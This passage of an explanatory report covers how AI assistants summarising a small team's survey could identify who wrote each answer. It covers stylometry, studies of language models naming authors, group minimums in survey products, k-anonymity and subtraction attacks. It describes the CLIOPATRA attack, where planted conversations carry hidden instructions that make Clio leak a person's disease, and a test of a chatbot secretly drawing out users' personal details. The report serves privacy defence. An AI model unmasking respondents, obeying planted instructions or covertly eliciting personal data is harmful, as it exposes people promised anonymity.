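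People reading about the team can use other facts that the Reddit system had to ignore. For the split by date, the researchers told the model to leave out temporary circumstances, such as an illness or a recent move, because these would not show up in comments from a year or more later. A manager usually reads a survey within weeks of the team answering it, when a return from leave or a new baby is still a useful clue.

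A survey answer gives a model far less information than a Reddit history. Many comments in SynthPAI are as short as a survey answer, at 106 characters on average, but each invented person wrote about 26 of them and the models read them all together. A single answer about the ticket system may contain no personal facts. The risk grows if a chatbot runs the survey and asks follow-up questions. Li found that several scientists became identifiable only after the interviewing software had asked for more detail. Staab and colleagues had GPT-4 play both a user and a chatbot that secretly tried to learn the user's location, age and sex through friendly conversation. The chatbot guessed correctly 59% of the time.

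Most support engineers also have little about them online. The agent built by Lermen and colleagues identified 13 of 25 academics on Reddit but only 9 of 36 people who had asked for career advice in a software forum, probably because many of the forum users wrote about general topics without mentioning an employer or a project. *Anonymity at Risk?* (Nyffenegger, Stürmer and Niklaus, 2023) reports a similar contrast. The models of that time often recognised the subjects of anonymised Wikipedia articles but struggled to identify the people in anonymised Swiss court decisions.

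A thin public record protects the team from strangers more than from their employer, which has years of their tickets, emails and chat messages. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (Pham, Sheils and colleagues, 2026) tested something similar by comparing anonymous conversations with AI systems against each user's earlier conversations. At a setting that wrongly accepted 10% of outsiders, the comparison linked at least one conversation to the right person for roughly 50% to 75% of coding assistant users. For users of a general chatbot, the figure was at most about 10%. A single correct link is easier to get for someone with many conversations, as some users may have had, but the result suggests that old work messages can help identify who wrote new ones.

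The layout of the survey file also affects how easily the assistant can identify people. If eight people answer six open questions, the file contains 48 short texts. When each person's six answers are in one row, the assistant can combine every fact in them, much as the film experiment combined opinions of ten films. If the answers to each question are shuffled separately, the assistant first has to work out which ones came from the same person, which it may be able to do from the writing style.

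## Identifying people from how they write

A comment with no personal facts can still reveal who wrote it. Suppose a member of the support team answers, "Ticket search is slow -- painfully slow -- & nobody owns it." Any of the eight could hold that opinion, and neither the rota nor the staff directory helps to rule anyone out. But if only Joe joins clauses with double hyphens and writes "&" for "and", anyone who reads the team chat may recognise him as the writer.

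Style includes spelling, punctuation, sentence length and structure, favourite phrases, and layout, such as a habit of writing one-sentence paragraphs. It also includes how often someone uses ordinary words like "the" and "but", which depends little on the subject. Stylometry measures these habits as numbers. A classic method called Burrows' Delta counts how often each writer uses the most common words, converts each count into standard deviations above or below the average, and averages the gaps between two writers. A small average gap means their styles are similar.

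When the manager weighed up who had complained about handover notes, the probabilities were guesses about a colleague's habits. An assistant that can search the team chat can count instead. Suppose "&" appears in 60% of Joe's messages and in 5% of everyone else's, which makes it 12 times as likely to come from Joe. The probability that Joe wrote the comment is then 12 / (12 + 7), or 63%. If the double hyphens favour Joe by another five to one, and the two habits are independent, it rises to 60 / (60 + 7), or 90%. (This assumes that people write in surveys as they do in chat, and some will take more care.)

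A summary in the assistant's own words hides most of these habits from the manager, unlike a word-for-word quotation. But the assistant has still read the original comment. It may recognise the author because its training data included other things that person wrote, or it may compare the comment with writing samples from a few known people and pick the closest match.

### Naming an author from memory

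The best evidence on recognition from memory is *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, by Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), the full study behind the peer-review result that co-author Iyyer reported. The researchers gave each model a single text and asked it to name the author, give its evidence and state its confidence. The models had no web search, list of candidates or writing samples for comparison. They couldn't have memorised the answers, because the 18,677 texts were either private or newer than the models' training data.

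The largest set consisted of 15,136 reviews that 3,342 researchers had written for ICML 2020, a machine learning conference. The reviewers' names had never been public. One author, who had co-chaired the conference programme, ran these tests alone so that no colleague saw the reviews. Claude Fable 5.2 identified the correct reviewer for 55% of the reviews. The figure was 49% for the older Anthropic model Claude Opus 5.5, 38% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 22% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and 5% for the open-weight model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

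The researchers also collected 1,258 recent Reddit comments from 32 forums and asked AI models for each writer's username. Fable 5.2 got 31% right, compared with 17% for Opus 5.5, which Anthropic had released less than two months earlier. The rate ranged from 13% in a forum about anthropology to 79% in one about the programming language C++.

All of these comments were at least 200 words long, much longer than most survey answers, and length affects how often a model can name the author. Among newly published short stories and novel excerpts, Fable 5.2 named the author of 14% of those under 500 words and 43% of those over 4,000, though each group had only about 30 texts.

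Fable 5.2's confidence levels were informative but too low. On the public texts, it gave a quarter of its answers a confidence of 25% or more, and 87% of those answers were right. Only 0.3% of all its answers were wrong names with a confidence of 80% or more. At the same 25% threshold, Opus 5.5 was right 76% of the time, Gemini 4 Argon 53% and DeepSeek 7%. Depending on the model, a manager who sees a name marked "30% confident" might dismiss a guess that is probably right or believe one that is almost certainly wrong.

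The models relied on content as well as style. In one journal review, Fable 5.2 picked out the reviewer's self-description as "primarily a wellbeing researcher", a specialist view of how economic growth relates to happiness, British spelling and slightly non-native syntax. According to its explanation, the subject narrowed the candidates to a few specialists, and the language ruled out most of those. Fable 5.2 identified 80% of reviewers who cited their own work, compared with 17% of those who didn't.

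Desai and colleagues tested how much a paper's subject alone reveals about who wrote it. They showed Opus 5.5 five keywords from each of 34 recent papers and asked who works on that topic, and it named one of the paper's authors 12% of the time. This rose to 53% when it saw the title and abstract, and to 76% when it saw the full text and was asked who wrote it. The gap was wider for journal reviews, where Opus 5.5 named the reviewer 2% of the time from the title and abstract of the paper under review and 28% of the time from the review itself. These gaps don't measure style alone, because a full text also contains more facts and opinions.

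### Writers the models don't know

Recognition from memory works only on people whose writing a model has probably seen. Desai and colleagues asked each model to rate its familiarity with each person on a list of names, from 0 to 3. Fable 5.2 correctly named the reviewer for 76% of the ICML reviews written by people it rated 3, and for none of those written by people it rated 0. On Reddit, it correctly identified who wrote 69% of comments by users with more than 500 posts in the same forum over a year, but only 2% of comments by users with no posts there in that time.

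This protects most employees, at least for now, because they have published little under their own names. An engineer who has posted for years in a programming forum is less safe, although the model may produce only a username, which the manager would still have to connect to a colleague.

The protection weakens as models reason for longer. At its lowest reasoning setting, Fable 5.2 named the writer of 8% of comments from Reddit accounts that were slightly familiar to it, and this rose to 38% at the highest setting. For accounts it reported as unfamiliar, the rate was zero at every setting except the highest, where it was 8%.

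The team also can't count on the model to refuse to identify people. When the researchers queried Fable 5.2 through Anthropic's interface for developers, it gave no answer for 14 of the 1,258 Reddit comments. Through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, it gave no answer for 323, most often because of the risk of naming the wrong person. The same model can therefore be much more likely to name people in one product than in another.

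### Choosing among colleagues

Being unknown to the model stops helping once the assistant can read the team's past messages, which have names attached.

Given only a text and a list of candidates' names, a model does little better than guessing who wrote it. *Author Representation Strategies for Zero-Shot Authorship Attribution* (2026) tested three open models this way. The best model was right 43% of the time with three candidates and 8% with 15, where blind guessing would give 33% and 7%. Samples of each candidate's writing make the difference, so restricting access to past messages is a useful precaution.

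*The Assistant Erased You* (Malik and Awan, 2026) reports the most relevant test with samples. It used real emails by 20 people from the energy company Enron, held back 80 messages, and had two programs learn each person's style from the rest. One program counts short runs of letters and words and learns which counts distinguish the writers. The other, LUAR, turns each text into an embedding designed to be similar for texts by the same author, and picks the person whose average embedding is closest to the message's. The counting program identified the writer of 75 of the 80 messages (94%), and LUAR identified 71%.

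Some of that success came from signatures and quoted text. After Malik and Awan removed these, the scores fell to 85% and 58%, which are better estimates of how well this would work on an anonymous survey. The counting program also picks up what people write about, which would help less in a team whose members all handle the same kind of ticket.

Language models could already make such comparisons in 2024. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025), a review, describes a method from that year that used Meta's Llama 3 70B and a single writing sample from each of ten candidates. It picked the right author about 85% of the time on film reviews and blog posts. Current models are much stronger than Llama 3 70B.

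| Test | Candidates | What the program had from each | Correct | Blind guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Author Representation Strategies for Zero-Shot Authorship Attribution* | 3 | Name only | 43% | 33% |
| *Author Representation Strategies for Zero-Shot Authorship Attribution* | 15 | Name only | 8% | 7% |
| 2024 method in *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* | 10 | One sample | About 85% | 10% |
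| Malik and Awan, emails without signatures | 20 | Past emails | 58% or 85% | 5% |
| Malik and Awan, personal blogs | 50 | About 119 posts | 81% or 82% | 2% |

The tests used different texts and programs, so the table can't show exactly how accuracy falls as a list gets longer. In the table, programs given writing samples from 50 people did far better than a model given only the names of three. Other things being equal, it should be easier to identify a writer from a list of eight than from a list of 20.

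*Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (2026) describes a method in which ordinary text-analysis software measures some features of a text and a language model judges others. The model then compares the anonymous text with a candidate's writing, using both sets of measurements as a guide. An office assistant that can run code and open the mail archive could do the same without a purpose-built program.

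The team's main protection is that survey answers are short. *AuthBench* (2026), a large multilingual test of authorship programs, measured how often the right author was among their first five results. The best score was 19% for short texts and 54% for the longest. The messages that Malik and Awan used averaged 190 words. If a typical survey answer is 20 words long, one person's six answers total 120 words, less than one average message. The 85% for emails is therefore probably too high for a single comment.

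Pooling texts makes up for some of this. In a test with 20 bloggers, LUAR identified every writer once it combined eight posts from each. This is another reason to shuffle the answers to each question separately, since an assistant will probably struggle to link one person's short answers by style alone.

In a survey that everyone answered, the assistant can also match all the responses at once. If it has confidently matched six of the eight, it only has to decide which of the two remaining people wrote which response. The tests above scored each text or writer separately, so they don't measure this advantage. But at 85% accuracy, a manager who matched the eight responses one at a time should expect about one wrong name.

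### Comments polished with AI

Some team members may ask an AI assistant to tidy their comments before submitting them. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) measured how language models change personal stories when they rewrite them, and found consistent shifts in 13 features of style. The largest shifts were in vocabulary and in the small, common words that stylometry depends on.

This protects the writer more when the assistant edits heavily. When Malik and Awan had a small language model rewrite the Enron emails for clarity and professionalism, LUAR's accuracy fell from 71% to 19%. Commercial assistants from OpenAI and Google gave similar results. Correcting only grammar and spelling lowered the counting program's score by less than four points. Even when the assistant was asked to keep the author's voice, LUAR lost most of its ability to tell the writers apart.

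Heavy rewriting affected the counting program less. On the emails without signatures, its accuracy fell from 85% to about 55%, still 11 times the 5% expected from guessing among 20 people. Both programs were trained only on original messages, so someone who first rewrote the old emails with the same assistant and trained on those might identify writers more accurately.

Desai and colleagues tested a rewrite whose purpose was to hide the author. They asked Gemini 4 Argon to make each writer's style less identifiable while keeping the meaning, then had two models name the author from memory. The results for Opus 5.5 were:

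| Kind of text | Correct before rewriting | Correct after rewriting | Share of correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private peer reviews | 41% | 16% | 62% |
| Reddit comments | 17% | 10% | 38% |
| Public peer reviews | 21% | 15% | 29% |
| Stories | 20% | 16% | 19% |
| Research papers | 35% | 31% | 10% |

Rewriting helped least with papers and stories, because the subject or plot remains after the wording changes. It also did little to hide authors whose work was familiar to the model. Opus 5.5 named the writer for 32 of 34 stories by such authors before the rewrite, and for 27 or 28 after it. The researchers did not repeat this test with Fable 5.2, which might have recognised more.

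Texts that people had already written with AI show a similar pattern. Fable 5.2 named the author of 45% of the public reviews that the detection program Pangram labelled human, 24% of those it labelled mixed and under 4% of those it labelled AI. Some of this difference may be because reviewers who write everything themselves are better known.

In a small team, AI polish can itself help identify who wrote a comment. If only two of the eight use an AI assistant for their writing, a polished comment leaves two candidates, even if little of the writer's own style survives. If seven use one, the only unpolished comment identifies its writer. Recent models are good at spotting heavily rewritten messages, although Malik and Awan warn that detectors may miss them. In tests by Desai and colleagues, Fable 5.2 recognised AI prose in 81% of documents in which a person had supplied the ideas and a model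 had written, rewritten or polished the text. A survey tool that rewrites every comment in the same way would remove this clue, but not the facts in the comments.

### When the assistant knows whose account it is using

An assistant may have its user's name before it reads any of the answers. In an early run, Desai and colleagues saw Claude Code quote the account holder's email address while attributing a text that person had written. They ran the main author tests through the developer interface instead, to keep account details away from the models.

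According to *user awareness in frontier models*, by Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, Claude Code includes the user's email address in the material the model reads when the user is logged in to an Anthropic account. A model may also find the user's name in personal files or in the settings of Git, a program that tracks changes to code.

This matters if the person who prepares the summary also answered the survey. Suppose the team lead is one of the eight respondents and runs the answers through an assistant on their own account. The assistant then has one respondent's name and may have that person's files to compare with the comments. It could correctly identify the lead's response, or attribute someone else's to the lead because it has no other name.

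Account information can also mislead an employee who wants to know whether their writing style identifies them. If they paste a comment into their own assistant and it replies with their name, the name may have come from the account rather than the writing. A fairer check would use an account with no connection to them.

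## Setting a minimum group size

Employee survey products try to protect people by hiding the results of very small groups. An administrator sets a group minimum, and the tool shows results for a group only if at least that many of its members answered the survey. With a minimum of five, the support team's manager would see results for the whole team of eight but not for the three night workers alone.

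### Three, five or ten

Vendors mostly set the minimum at three, five or ten people. On their help pages, they justify these numbers by the general risk that a manager could guess who said what, but they cite no tests. Some arithmetic shows how much each minimum protects people.

If only two people answer and the tool shows their average score, each can work out the other's score. Three is the smallest group in which this doesn't always work. Microsoft's *Manage Viva Glint confidentiality thresholds* and Workday's *FAQ* on survey confidentiality both give three as the lowest minimum for scores in a confidential survey. An average from three people can still reveal individual scores. If three colleagues rate their workload from 1 to 5 and the average is 1.67, their scores add up to 5, so they must be 1, 1 and 3 or 1, 2 and 2. The manager learns that nobody gave more than a 3, and a respondent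 who gave a 3 knows that both colleagues gave a 1.

In a group of five, a respondent who subtracts their own score from the total learns only the sum of the other four. Four people would have to share their scores to be certain of the fifth person's score, while in a group of three, only two would. Extreme averages still reveal a lot about individual scores, but they are less likely in larger groups.

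A minimum of ten is more common for comments, which can contain clues to who wrote them. The earlier formula for a reader's chance of correctly guessing the writer gives these results when each clue favours the writer by six to one:

| People in the group | No clues | One clue | Two clues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33% | 75% | 95% |
| 5 | 20% | 60% | 90% |
| 10 | 10% | 40% | 80% |

With two clues, raising the minimum group size from three to ten lowers the chance of identifying someone from 95% to 80%. Removing one clue lowers it to 75%, even in a group of three. With both clues, the group would need 145 people for the chance to fall to 20%, the same as a blind guess among five people. A minimum group size therefore protects comments much less than it protects scores.

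The right minimum also depends on how sensitive the topic is. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), which sets out privacy rules for data about Claude's users, compares two findings that each narrow the possible people to the same twenty. Revealing that they want advice on ending a relationship is much more serious than revealing that they like swimming.

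### What each minimum counts

Three widely documented products are Microsoft's Viva Glint, Culture Amp and Workday's Peakon. The table gives their minimums according to Microsoft's documentation as of November 2025, Workday's from 2024 and 2025, and Culture Amp's as of December 2026:

| Product | Scores | Comments | AI summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viva Glint | 5 people by default, 3 at the lowest | 10 people by default | Unclear whether it counts people or comments |
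| Culture Amp | The organisation chooses; the examples use 5 people | The organisation chooses, usually the same number | 5 "meaningful" comments on a question |
| Peakon | The organisation chooses, 3 people at the lowest | The organisation chooses | 10 comments |

Anyone who commissions a summary should check the settings for that survey. In Glint, a change to the general settings also applies to surveys that have already closed, so an organisation could lower the minimum after people have answered. According to Ellis's *Confidentiality Protections in Reporting*, Culture Amp fixes the settings when a survey starts and shows them to respondents on the welcome page.

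A minimum of ten could mean ten people who answered the survey, ten people who wrote comments, or ten comments. Glint's minimum for comments counts everyone who answered, whether or not they wrote anything. In an example from Microsoft's *Understand Viva Glint confidentiality and suppression in reports*, 13 people answered and left four comments. The manager can read all four because 13 is more than ten. A summary of those comments would reflect what at most four people wrote.

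It is unclear whether Glint's AI assistant, Copilot, would write that summary. In a guide for managers, Microsoft states that Copilot gives no summary if the "comment count" is below the confidentiality threshold, which would rule out a summary of four comments. In its FAQ, Microsoft states that Copilot follows the threshold of the report on screen and leaves out topics with too few "comment respondents". The threshold for a comments report applies to the number of survey respondents, so under that rule Copilot might summarise the four comments together but leave out each separate topic. An administrator could find out by running a trial survey in which 13 people respond and four leave comments.

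Culture Amp requires at least five "meaningful" comments on a question to write a summary, which means that each has more than two words and that the software has found a topic and a sentiment in it. If a question has fewer than 20 comments, the tool also shows three representative ones to readers who have permission to see comments. With only five comments, those readers would see three of the five along with the summary. The software also writes separate summaries of positive and negative comments if there are enough of each, so a reader who sees only a negative summary can infer that fewer than five people wrote something positive.

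According to Workday's *Concept* page on AI summaries, Peakon's minimum is ten comments. Peakon separately checks how many employees answered the survey, but one employee can comment on several questions. If the support team's survey has six open questions, two people who answer them all produce 12 comments. If the team has also passed the check on respondents, a summary could be based on only two people's comments. That check can be loose. In an example from Workday's *Set Comment Visibility Thresholds*, comments are visible if six people answered at some point in the past year and three of them answered in the current round. Workday warns elsewhere that a lower threshold can make it easier to guess who left a comment.

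Some minimums exist mainly to make the output useful. Peakon's separate feature for finding topics in comments used to need 50 substantial comments. Workday cut this to ten in 2026 so that smaller sets of comments could still produce "meaningful, thematic trends", according to its *Friday, 17th April* release note. Other products have no extra minimum for AI. Quantum Workplace's *Summary Assistant* will summarise any number of comments once the survey has met its general threshold.

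Glint's default settings would hide comments from a team of eight. Culture Amp with a minimum of five would show them and could summarise them. Peakon could also do both if the organisation had set its comment minimum at eight or lower.

### The limits of k-anonymity in a small group

A group minimum works like k-anonymity, with the minimum as k and the team or shift as the quasi-identifier. In a team of eight, a k of five allows no breakdown at all, because any way of dividing eight people in two leaves four or fewer on one side. A k of three would allow the split between night and day workers. In general, a team needs at least 2k members before anyone can split it once. (Even when the smaller part is hidden, a reader may be able to recover its result by subtraction, so many products hide a second group as well.)

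Even when a group meets the minimum size, a summary can reveal what each person said if everyone gave the same answer. If a summary reports that all eight members of a team don't trust their manager, the manager knows how each of them answered. Unanimous answers are more likely in small groups. If each person independently has a 90% chance of saying that they are overworked, everyone will say so 73% of the time in a group of three, 43% in a group of eight and about 0.5% in a group of 50.

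Respondents who read the results can also subtract their own answers, so the effective minimum for them is one lower than the setting. If seven of eight respondents say they don't trust the manager, the one who does knows how all the others answered.

Free text is a further problem because k-anonymity requires a fixed list of quasi-identifiers, and comments don't have one. A survey tool can count how many people work nights if the staff file has a column for it, but no column records who has to leave for nursery pick-up or who types double hyphens. The comment about Tuesday nights comes from a group of eight respondents, so it passes a minimum of five, but its wording fits only one of them.

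A rule called l-diversity partly fixes the problem of unanimous answers. It requires every group of people who share their quasi-identifiers to include at least l different answers to the sensitive question. With l = 2, the tool would hide the result if all eight people distrusted their manager. But it would show a result of seven to one, and a reader who assumed that any given person in the group distrusted the manager would be right seven times out of eight.

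A stricter version also considers how evenly the answers are spread. It requires the entropy, −Σ p ln p, to be at least ln l, where p is the share of people who gave each answer. An even split between two answers has an entropy of ln 2, which just meets l = 2. A seven-to-one split has an entropy of only 0.38, or ln 1.46, so the group fails.

However, l-diversity hides the results a manager may most need to see, such as eight people agreeing that the deployment process is unsafe. A manager who knows the rule may also infer from a missing result that nearly everyone agreed. The rule also works poorly on free text, because it would count "exhausted", "can't keep up" and "looking for another job" as three different answers, although they reveal much the same thing.

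### An audit that counted records instead of people

Even a simple count of people can go wrong. *WELD* (Sun, 2025) describes a dataset from a technology company in China, where software estimated 49 employees' emotions from their faces on office cameras over 30 months. The data replace names with codes from P01 to P49. Sun's k-anonymity audit reports a smallest group of eight and a median of 91, although the dataset covers only 49 people. Both figures are well above the five that Sun describes as common in research on people.

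Sun grouped the records by employee code, month, hour of the day, and whether it was a weekday or a weekend. Because the employee code is included, each group contains only one person's records. A group of 91 might be 91 readings of P07's face between ten and eleven o'clock on weekdays in March. If the audit had counted people, k would have been 1 for every group. The figures look wrong even as counts of records, because Sun also reports that at least one employee had only one record, so the smallest group could not have contained eight.

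A better audit would leave out the code when forming groups and then count the different codes in each group. This would still understate the risk, because all of a person's records share one code. A manager with the leave calendar could look for a code that has no records from the weeks a particular employee was away. Sun gives the full dataset only to approved researchers, which limits who could try this.

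Sun also simulated an attacker who knew when one employee had been present. The attack succeeded in 6.4% of 10,000 trials, which Sun calls indistinguishable from a chance rate of 5 in 49, or 10.2%. But a single blind guess among 49 people would be right about 2% of the time. The 10.2% rate would be the correct comparison if the attacker had five guesses, but the paper doesn't mention five guesses. Another passage in the paper describes 1,000 trials and a different measure of success, so the test is weak evidence that the employees are safe.

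The same mistake is easy to make with a ticket queue or chat log, where 40 messages may come from two people. Anyone who commissions a summary can guard against it by asking how many different people each figure represents.

### Applying the minimum to themes

A summary is safer if the minimum applies to each theme as well as to the whole survey, so that the assistant reports a theme only if enough different people raised it. Suppose the support team's comments include these four:

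| Theme | Comments | People | Minimum of 3 | Minimum of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket search is slow | 9 | 6 | Report | Report |
| Handover notes are useless | 5 | 4 | Report | Leave out |
| On-call swaps come out too late | 3 | 3 | Report | Leave out |
| Tuesday night deployments are unfair | 4 | 1 | Leave out | Leave out |

One person mentioned the Tuesday nights in answer to four different questions. A minimum of three comments would let this theme into the summary, but a minimum of three people would keep it out.

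To count people, the software needs a record of which comments came from the same respondent. This conflicts with the earlier advice to shuffle the answers to each question, but an ordinary program can hold the respondent codes and keep them from the assistant. The assistant first labels each comment with a theme. The program then counts how many respondents raised each theme and deletes the comments on any theme raised by fewer than the minimum. Finally, the assistant writes the summary from the remaining comments.

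The preparer can sometimes keep a small theme by merging it with another. If the person who complained about Tuesday nights is not one of the three who mentioned on-call swaps, four people are unhappy with "the out-of-hours schedule". The summary then has to keep to that broad wording, because adding "especially on Tuesday nights" would bring back a detail that only one person gave.

A theme can also reach the minimum and still identify everyone who raised it. If the summary reports that three people find night shifts exhausting, and only three people work nights, the manager can be fairly sure what each of them wrote. The preparer should therefore compare how many people raised a theme with how many could plausibly have raised it. A minimum of five would prevent this case.

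A minimum for themes also removes serious complaints that only one person makes, such as a report of bullying. The survey should tell people where else they can take such complaints.

### Clio and the attack on it

Anthropic uses a minimum for themes on a far larger scale. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a system that summarises how people use Claude without requiring staff to read their conversations. It protects privacy in four steps:

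1. A model summarises each conversation and leaves out private details.
2. The system groups similar summaries and discards any group with too few accounts or conversations.
3. A model writes a title and description for each remaining group, again without private details.
4. Another model checks the descriptions and removes any group whose description still contains private information.

Tamkin and colleagues tested the system on 5,000 conversations, using a model to rate how identifiable the text was at each stage. About 10% of the raw conversations contained private information, compared with 1.5% of the individual summaries and none of the group descriptions. They also tested the rating model on 1,237 examples, about half containing invented private details, and it was right 98% of the time.

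In August 2026 Anthropic reported that three outside research groups had used the system, now called Anthropic Insights, to study roughly 250,000 conversations each. The researchers saw only the combined results, according to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026). Privacy specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from those results and failed, but they linked one group of conversations to a popular open-source project because the description had kept some of the project's distinctive wording. In response, Anthropic plans to raise the minimum number of users "substantially".

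Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, show how an attacker could get around such a minimum. Suppose the attacker knows a person's age, gender and one symptom, and wants to know which disease that person discussed with Claude. If the minimum is 50 conversations, the attacker submits 49 that mention the same details, so that the system will group them with the target's. Each contains hidden instructions to state the disease in the description. If the target's conversation joins the group, the total reaches 50 and the system publishes the description. If it doesn't, the system discards the group. (Clio also requires a minimum number of accounts, so a real attacker would have to spread the conversations across many of them.)

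Annamalai and colleagues tried this on a local copy of Clio, mixing the conversations of 100 invented patients with 1,000 real conversations from a public dataset. When the copy ran on Claude models, the attack identified the disease for 39% of the patients, compared with 22% for a model that guessed from the known details alone. A more cautious version, which answered only when the published description clearly contained an answer, was always right but answered for only 17% of patients. When the copy ran on Alibaba's open Qwen models instead, the cautious version answered for 65% of patients, and 98% of those answers were right.

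The attack worked less often when there were more conversations. When the attacker knew five symptoms, the cautious version produced an answer for 26% of patients among 1,000 conversations, 8% among 10,000 and 2% among 100,000. These results also come from the copy running on Claude models. Even at 100,000 conversations, all of the answers were correct.

Across the four families of models that Annamalai and colleagues tested, the attack extracted the disease from 163 group descriptions, and the model that runs Clio's final check flagged none of them. It gave more than half of them the top privacy rating, on the grounds that age and gender are common details and the medical conditions were generic. It assessed each detail separately and did not account for the combination, which pointed to one person.

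Anthropic considers planting conversations possible but "so difficult that it is far out of proportion to the reward". An attacker would not know a study's dates or questions in advance, and the planted conversations would have to be randomly sampled from among a huge number of others. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people they know, could learn a study's design, and that the audit did not consider this kind of attack. Nobody has published a test on the live system. The attack would probably succeed only rarely at Anthropic's scale, but the results for smaller datasets are more worrying for a workplace.

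In a workplace survey, someone could easily get past the minimum by adding responses. Suppose the minimum is five and only three engineers have answered. If the team lead and a colleague close to the manager add their own responses, the tool will show the results. The two of them can then ignore their own answers and know that the rest came from the other three.

### What this leaves to report about eight people

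A team summary can't meet Clio's privacy standard. Tamkin and colleagues accept a description that could apply to a few thousand people, but treat details that identify a 15-person business as private. Even the vaguest sentence in the support team's summary refers to one of eight people. According to Annamalai and colleagues, OpenAI's published research on ChatGPT use reports only results that combine 100 users, far more than a single team has.

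The support team could still copy Clio's method with a lower minimum. With a minimum of five people per theme, the manager would see only one of the four themes in the table, slow ticket search, with no breakdown by shift or seniority. With a minimum of three, the manager would also learn about the handover notes and the on-call swaps, but the people who raised them would be easier to identify.

Another option is to combine several teams. Five similar teams would have 40 members, 15 of whom work nights. If ten of the 15 complained about night deployments, a summary for the whole department could report the problem even with a minimum of ten. Nobody could tell from the number alone which ten had complained. The head of department would have reason to review the night rota, but the support team's manager would not know whether anyone on their team had complained.

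## Preventing answers from being combined

A group minimum applies to one result at a time, so it doesn't stop a reader from comparing two results. Ellis gives an example from Culture Amp in which eight people have an average engagement score of 85%. Seven of them are in the technology team, which averages 90%. The eighth is the only respondent from the legal team. The tool hides the legal team's score because one person is below the minimum, but a reader can work it out:

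8 × 85% − 7 × 90% = 680% − 630% = 50%

This is called a subtraction attack, and rounding does little to stop it in a group this small. If the tool rounds both averages to the nearest whole percentage, the reader can still work out that the legal employee scored between 42.5% and 57.5%. The calculation multiplies the rounding error by the size of the group, so with averages for 800 and 799 people it would reveal nothing.

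The two results can also come from different dates. Suppose the support team's manager opens the survey when seven people have answered, and their average workload score is 3.86 out of 5. After the last person answers, the average is 3.5. The seven scores add up to 27 and the eight to 28, so the last person gave a 1. The manager probably knows who that was, because they sent the reminder. Written summaries can identify people in the same way. If Wednesday's summary includes a complaint about the deployment schedule that wasn't in Monday's, the complaint came from whoever answered in between.

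When someone joins or leaves between two surveys, the calculation is less reliable because the others may have changed their answers. Suppose eight people's scores add up to 28 in spring, one person leaves, and the remaining seven scores add up to 23 in autumn. If nobody else's score changed, the person who left gave a 5, but that estimate could be off by a point for every point a colleague's score changed.

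### Hiding a second group

Complementary suppression is the usual defence against subtraction within one report. It has three steps:

1. The tool hides every group below the minimum.
2. It checks whether a reader could recover a hidden result by subtracting the visible groups from the total.
3. If so, it also hides the next smallest group, even if that group meets the minimum.

In the Culture Amp example, the tool would hide the technology team's 90% and show only the average for all eight people.

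Products differ in when they hide a second group. According to Ellis, Culture Amp offers three settings. "None" never hides a second group. "Basic", the recommended default, hides one only when a group has a single respondent. "Strong" hides one whenever a group is below the minimum. Viva Glint uses a suppression threshold, which is two by default. If all the hidden groups together have fewer respondents than the threshold, it also hides the next smallest group.

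Suppose the support team's minimum is five and the report compares its five day workers with its three night workers. The day workers meet the minimum and the night workers don't. Under Basic or Glint's default, the manager would see the averages for the whole team and the day workers, and could work out the night workers' average by subtraction. Only Strong would also hide the day workers' average.

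An example in Microsoft's *Understanding Viva Glint confidentiality* has the same weakness. A manager has four teams, with one, one, six and six respondents to a question. Glint hides the scores of the two teams with one respondent but shows those of both larger teams and the overall result, because two hidden people meet the threshold. The manager can therefore work out the sum of the two hidden scores. On a five-point scale, a sum of 2 means both people gave a 1, and a sum of 3 means one gave a 1 and the other a 2.

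Strong also has gaps. Ellis notes that the second group it hides may be below the minimum too. If groups of one and two people are hidden and a group of nine is visible, a reader can still work out the combined result for the three.

Readers may also get around suppression by filtering a report to isolate a group that should be hidden. Glint has a setting called filter suppression that stops this, but an administrator has to switch it on. Filtering by an answer, such as showing only people who are unhappy in their jobs, is riskier because the filter uses confidential information. For these filters, Microsoft sets a minimum of 10 people for scores and 20 for comments, even if the survey's usual minimums are lower.

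Glint makes an exception and shows the second group's result if that group has at least 400 respondents. One person can change the average of 401 people by at most 0.01 on a five-point scale, so a reader can't work out that person's score by subtraction if the tool rounds averages to one decimal place. But if a report also shows how many people chose each score, a reader can subtract those counts to find the person's score, however large the group is.

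Suppression removes even more when a report divides people in two ways at once. To hide one cell in such a table, a census agency must also hide another in the same row, another in the same column, and the cell that completes the rectangle, as Denning and Schlörer (1983) describe in *Inference Controls for Statistical Databases*. Sorting the support team by night work and leave produces only four cells, so protecting one requires hiding all four.

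### Asking around a minimum

These defences work best when the tool knows in advance which groups a reader can see. In the 1970s, computer scientists studied databases that let users define their own groups but blocked questions about very small ones. *The Tracker* (Denning, Denning and Schwartz, 1979) showed that users could almost always get around this rule.

Their example is an invented university department with 12 employees. The database gives salary totals only for groups of two to ten people. It needs the upper limit because a total for 11 people reveals the twelfth person's salary by subtraction. A user who knows that Dodd is the only female computer science professor can find her salary by asking for the total paid to women, $90,000, and the total paid to women who are not computer science professors, $75,000. The difference, $15,000, is Dodd's salary. The second group is called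 a tracker because subtracting its total from the first leaves only the target's salary.

Some trackers work for anyone in the database. The user can ask for the total paid to Dodd and all the men, which is $119,000, and then for Dodd and all the women, which is $90,000. Together these totals count Dodd twice and everyone else once. Subtracting the $194,000 paid to the whole department again leaves $15,000, which is Dodd's salary. The user can reuse "men" and "women" to find anyone else's salary.

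Denning and colleagues found that individual records could still be exposed even when the minimum group size was high enough to make the database useless for statistics. They concluded that a database can't keep every record secret while giving exact statistics for any group a user chooses.

A chat assistant with access to the survey is such a database, with far fewer limits on what a user can ask. A dashboard might offer filters for department and length of service, while a chat user can ask about "people who mentioned childcare" or "everyone except Dana". If the assistant refuses, the user can reword the question and try again.

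Answers in prose can reveal exact numbers too. In a team of eight, "all but one" means seven, and "most" means five, six or seven. Suppose the assistant only discusses groups of at least five, and the manager asks whether people are happy with the deployment rota:

| Group in the question | People | Answer |
|---|---|---|
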